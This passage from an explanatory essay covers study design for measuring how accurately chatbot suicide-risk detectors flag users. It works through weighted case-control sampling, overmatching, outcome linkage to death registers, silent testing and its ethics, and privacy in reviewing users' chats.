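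The developer then draws controls at random and mixes them with the cases. Reviewers read both up to the cut-off without knowing who died, much as radiologists reread old scans in mixed sets. The developer uses their labels to estimate how many cases looked dangerous by the cut-off. If reviewers see danger in only 20 of the 50 cases, a sensitivity of 60%, or 30 cases, would be impressive but perhaps suspicious. Some of the flags might be lucky, or the detector might have found a pattern that people miss.

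The last step is to weight each control by the number of accounts it represents. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* measured the effect of weighting on a breast cancer prediction model, using a population study in Rotterdam. The model's C-index, roughly the chance that it ranks someone who develops the disease above someone who doesn't, was 0.65 in the full cohort. In nested case-control samples from the same cohort, it was 0.61 without weighting and about 0.65 with it. The error from leaving out the weights was small there, but it can be much larger for a false-positive rate.

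All this takes most of a year, and by then the company may have replaced both the chatbot and the detector. The stored logs are still useful, because the developer can run each new detector on the same cases and controls. The developer should hold back some of those cases and controls, since a team that tests 20 detectors on the same 50 deaths will fit the detector to those deaths.

### A worked example with a million accounts

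Suppose the cohort has 1,000,000 accounts and 50 of the users die by suicide within six months, which is close to the number expected from the worldwide suicide rate. The detector had flagged 30 of them, so its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%.

A simple search finds 20,000 accounts whose users had discussed distress, including the accounts of 40 of the 50 people who died. The developer draws 200 controls from this group and 200 from the other 980,000 accounts, then runs the detector on all 400 controls.

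| Group | Accounts | Deaths | Controls | Flagged controls | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed distress | 20,000 | 40 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 5,988 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 10 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 4,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50 | 400 | 61 | 10,888 |

For each group, the estimate is the number of surviving users times the share of its controls that the detector flagged:

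false positives = 19,960 × 60/200 + 979,990 × 1/200 ≈ 10,900

The detector wrongly flags 10,888 of the 999,950 survivors, a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. Its precision is 30 / (30 + 10,888), or about 0.27%, so about one flag in 364 is correct.

If the developer had simply pooled the controls, 61 flags out of 400 would have given a false-positive rate of 15%, about 14 times too high. Precision calculated directly from the sample, with its 30 flagged cases and 61 flagged controls, would be about a third, which would make the detector look better than it is.

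The weighted estimate is also imprecise, because nearly half of the estimated false positives come from one flagged control. The 95% interval for a rate of one in 200 is about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the detector could be wrongly flagging from about 120 to 27,000 people in the large group. Its precision could be as low as 0.09% or as high as 0.5%. Even 0.09% is above the 0.07% at which one economic analysis found a phone call and a safety plan worthwhile, but the range is too wide to show whether the detector meets the 0.2% needed to make a course of therapy worthwhile.

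The large group therefore needs a much larger sample. With 20,000 controls and the same underlying rate, the detector would flag about 100, and the interval would narrow to between 0.41% and 0.61%. Counting flags only requires running the detector, so nobody would have to read those 20,000 logs. The reviewers' time is better spent on the distress group, where harmless users are hardest to tell from those in danger.

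### What to match on

The developer in this example could have made some comparisons fairer by matching each case to a similar control. Matching on length of use and on topic stops a detector from scoring well just by counting messages or recognizing the subject. Matching on expressed distress shows whether it can distinguish people whose despair ends in death from those whose despair passes.

But matched controls no longer represent ordinary users. If the developer had matched each of the 50 cases with one control from the same group, 40 of the controls would have come from the distress group. The detector would flag about 24% of the matched controls, compared with 1.1% of all survivors.

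As with the pairs from Wikipedia talk pages, matching also hides how much the matched variable predicts by itself. A rule that flags everyone who discusses distress would catch 40 of the 50 deaths, for a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 0.2%. The detector's precision is only slightly higher, at 0.27%, and it misses ten more deaths. But if cases and controls were matched for distress, the rule would flag as many controls as cases and look useless, so a developer who used only matched controls would not find out that a keyword search does nearly as well as the detector.

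The worst mistake is to match on something the danger has changed, which epidemiologists call overmatching. Suppose 60% of users who died had doubled their daily messages in the month before the cut-off, compared with 5% of other users. A detector that flags doubling has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the developer matches each case to a control whose use changed in the same way, 60% of the controls will also have doubled their messages, and the detector will flag cases and controls equally often. Matching on how much people wrote before that month would preserve the difference.

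Expressed distress is hard to match on because it is both a topic and a symptom. The biostatisticians who developed PRoBE advise matching only when the question requires it, and sampling by group avoids most of this problem. The developer can still compare cases with controls within the distress group. If 26 of the 30 flagged deaths were in that group, the detector flagged 65% of its cases and 30% of its controls, so it distinguishes them only modestly well. Weighting the groups still gives the overall rates. The borderline cases that Moore and colleagues asked companies to share could provide more of these difficult controls.

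### Checking the plan against medicine's checklists

Medical researchers have turned many of these lessons into questions for judging a study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 for evaluations of prediction models, whether or not the models use AI. The review *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applies the checklist to models that look for suicide risk in posts. The table paraphrases six of the questions and answers them for a typical incident-derived evaluation and for the design described here.

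| Question | Test on known incidents | Cohort with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people included represent those the model is for? | No | Yes, after weighting |
| Would the model have had all its inputs at the time of use? | Only with a cut-off point | Yes |
| Did those who prepared the inputs not know the outcome? | Rarely | Yes |
| Did those who judged the outcome not see the inputs? | Rarely | Yes |
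| Was the time between prediction and outcome appropriate? | Often unclear | Fixed in advance |
| If the developer balanced the classes, does the test set keep the natural balance? | No | Yes, after weighting |

The assessor has to judge how much a flaw matters, so a "no" does not automatically disqualify a study. A study with no flaws of this kind can still be uninformative. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, and the single flagged control in the example is a problem of imprecision, which only a bigger sample can fix.

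*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the checklist for medical tests. Assessors now begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, and judge each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one verdict. Separate judgments would help with chatbots because, if the company never learned of 20 deaths, its estimate of the detector's sensitivity could be badly wrong while its estimate of the false-positive rate would hardly change.

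### Deaths the company never hears about

Collecting the outcomes is the hardest step in practice. A user who dies usually stops writing, as does a user who switches to another chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, conclude that a company can't monitor harm to users directly because its usage data doesn't contain the necessary information. They monitor risky chatbot behaviour instead, which is sensible for finding faults in a chatbot but can't show whether a detector finds people in danger. They say the most important next step is to link their measurements to independently assessed outcomes.

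The company could link accounts to official records by giving a public health agency a list of coded identities, each with its group and whether the detector had flagged it. The agency would compare the list with the death register and return only the totals, so the company wouldn't learn who had died. The agency wouldn't see any chats. Blinded review would need more than totals, so reviewers would have to read the selected logs in a secure facility run by someone other than the company.

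Linking is slow and incomplete because many accounts have only a nickname and an email address, some people have several accounts, and each country has its own register and privacy law. Missed matches cause limited error if they are unrelated to the flags. If the agency could match only 80% of the dead, it would find 24 of the 30 flagged deaths and 16 of the 20 unflagged ones. Measured sensitivity would still be 60%, while measured precision would fall to 0.22%. The error is greater if users who hide their names also hide their intentions, because the deaths absent from the data would then be the ones the detector is most likely to miss.

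Another solution is a cohort of volunteers who agree beforehand to share both their chats and their health records. Medical researchers have built similar cohorts on a large scale. *Adiposity, inflammation, genetic variants and risk of post-menopausal breast cancer* used the PRoBE design with a biobank at an American health system, where 89% of the patients approached had agreed to give blood and researchers could link the samples to medical records. Far fewer people would presumably share their chats, but one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be enough for a cohort of a million. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and may write more carefully once they know that researchers are reading.

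A cohort of people already at high risk could be much smaller. In the American veterans' programme, suicide followed about one observation in 470 within six months. At that rate, about 50 of 23,500 volunteers would die by suicide in that period, enough for a usable estimate of the detector's sensitivity for such patients. The false-positive rate in this group would not apply to the general public, so the developer would have to measure the public's rate separately on ordinary traffic.

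Developers can also count less severe outcomes, such as suicide attempts and emergency treatment. In the high-risk group of one health-records model, about 20 times as many patients attempted suicide as died. A cohort of 50,000 might therefore provide as many cases when counting attempts as a cohort of a million would when counting deaths. Studies of violence probably have to use less severe outcomes, since a cohort of a million will almost never include a mass shooter. The developer should report results for each level of severity separately, because a detector may predict attempts well and deaths poorly. The outcome must also come from outside the chat, because a study that counts later messages about suicide as the outcome measures whether people who write about suicide keep writing about it.

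### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Following users forward measures a detector accurately only if nobody acts on its flags. Suppose staff respond to every flag and save a third of the flagged users who would have died. Deaths among flagged users fall from 30 to 20, and total deaths fall from 50 to 40. Measured sensitivity drops from 60% to 50%, and precision from 0.27% to 0.18%. If the response saved every flagged user who would have died, both would be zero. A company that compared two detectors on these measures could keep the one whose flags led to useless responses.

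A developer can avoid this problem by running a new detector silently before anyone uses its flags. Once staff do use them, the developer can instead compare responses by giving every flagged user some help and choosing the kind at random. For example, all flagged users might get a direct question about suicide and the number of a crisis line, and a random half might also be offered a call from a counsellor. The trial of pop-up warnings in neurology clinics was similar, since doctors in both groups could see the patient's risk estimate.

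Such a trial can show whether one response works better than another, which may matter more to users than the detector's accuracy. It can't show what would have happened with no response. It also has to be very large. If the offer of a call prevented a third of the deaths among flagged users, the trial would need about 43,000 flagged users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the rate in the example, that means monitoring nearly eight million accounts. A smaller trial could instead count attempts or how many people accepted the call.

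When staff can't call every user the detector flags, they can create a random comparison without making fewer calls. Suppose the detector flags 10,900 users and counsellors can call 2,000. The most alarming cases should come first. Among users with similar scores, a lottery can decide who gets the remaining calls. This is at least as fair as calling users in the order they were flagged, and it creates comparable groups of users who were and weren't called.

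### Helping people during the test

If every existing safeguard keeps working, a silent test doesn't have to involve leaving people in danger without help to see whether they die, which would be indefensible. Users would still get crisis-line numbers, and staff would still review flags from the old system. The test would withhold only a response to the new detector's flags, and nobody knows before the test whether those flags predict anything. In the example, 363 out of 364 flags would be wrong.

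This argument has limits. Some of the sealed flags would point to messages that any reader would recognise as an emergency. A company that had recorded such a flag and done nothing would struggle to justify this to the family as research, especially after a lawsuit in which parents cited hundreds of flags on their son's messages. If the company stored the logs and ran the detector afterwards, no flags would exist while the users were still alive, but a company that could have looked and chose not to isn't obviously in a better moral position.

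A reasonable compromise is to unseal flags immediately when they indicate explicit and immediate danger. Those users would get help at once, and the developer would count them separately. They are likely to be the easiest cases to detect, so leaving them out would make the detector look worse than it is. The developer should therefore report two results, one that excludes these users and one that counts them all as correct flags. The detector's true accuracy should lie between the two. An independent board could also review the sealed flags every month and end the test early if they proved accurate. A silent test is no longer acceptable once good evidence shows that acting on the flags saves lives.

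### Reading harmless users' chats

In the worked example, reviewers who labelled every case and control would read the private conversations of 400 people who came to no harm. Many of these people had written about the worst moments of their lives. Deleting names protects their privacy only a little, because months of chats usually contain enough detail to identify someone.

To protect privacy, Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, validating detectors on synthetic and outside data so that staff don't have to routinely read users' chats, encrypting the results and keeping them only as long as necessary, and never using the flags to judge individual users.

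These rules suit the detectors they were written for. A conversation-level risk detector can't follow the last rule, because its purpose is to pick out individual users. Much of its evidence is in what users write, and a follow-up study has to keep the flags until the outcomes are known. Akpinar and colleagues also caution that a detector's probabilities may not carry over from test data to real traffic, which is why controls are drawn from real traffic.

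Some of the intrusion is avoidable. Software can count the flags, so people need to read only the cases and the controls chosen for blinded review. Akpinar and colleagues limited their own reading when they checked detectors on Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. They drew 100 flags from different groups, hid from the annotator which detector had raised them, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The resulting estimates had wide margins of error.

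The company could also ask the selected controls for permission, although people with something to hide would be more likely to refuse. If it does, it should ask a random selection of flagged and unflagged users, so that nobody can infer from the request that the detector flagged them as possibly suicidal.

### Where a test on incidents is the right tool

Checking that a known failure has not come back doesn't require matched controls or forward follow-up, because the check concerns only the old transcript. Rerunning that transcript before every release takes little time or effort.

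The result should be a list of passes and failures, not a percentage. A detector that passes 47 of 50 old incidents does not have a sensitivity of 94%, and knowing which three it failed is more useful than the score. Each incident also needs its own cut-off point.

Detectors built on language models can give different answers to the same text, so a single run isn't enough to test one. A detector that misses an incident one time in five has an 80% chance of catching it in a single run, but only an 11% chance of catching it ten times in a row.

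The list should include some harmless conversations that resemble the incidents, so that a detector can't pass just by flagging more of everything. A detector trained on the original transcript may have memorised it, so a rewritten version with the same signs of danger in different words is a better test of whether the developer has fixed the failure.
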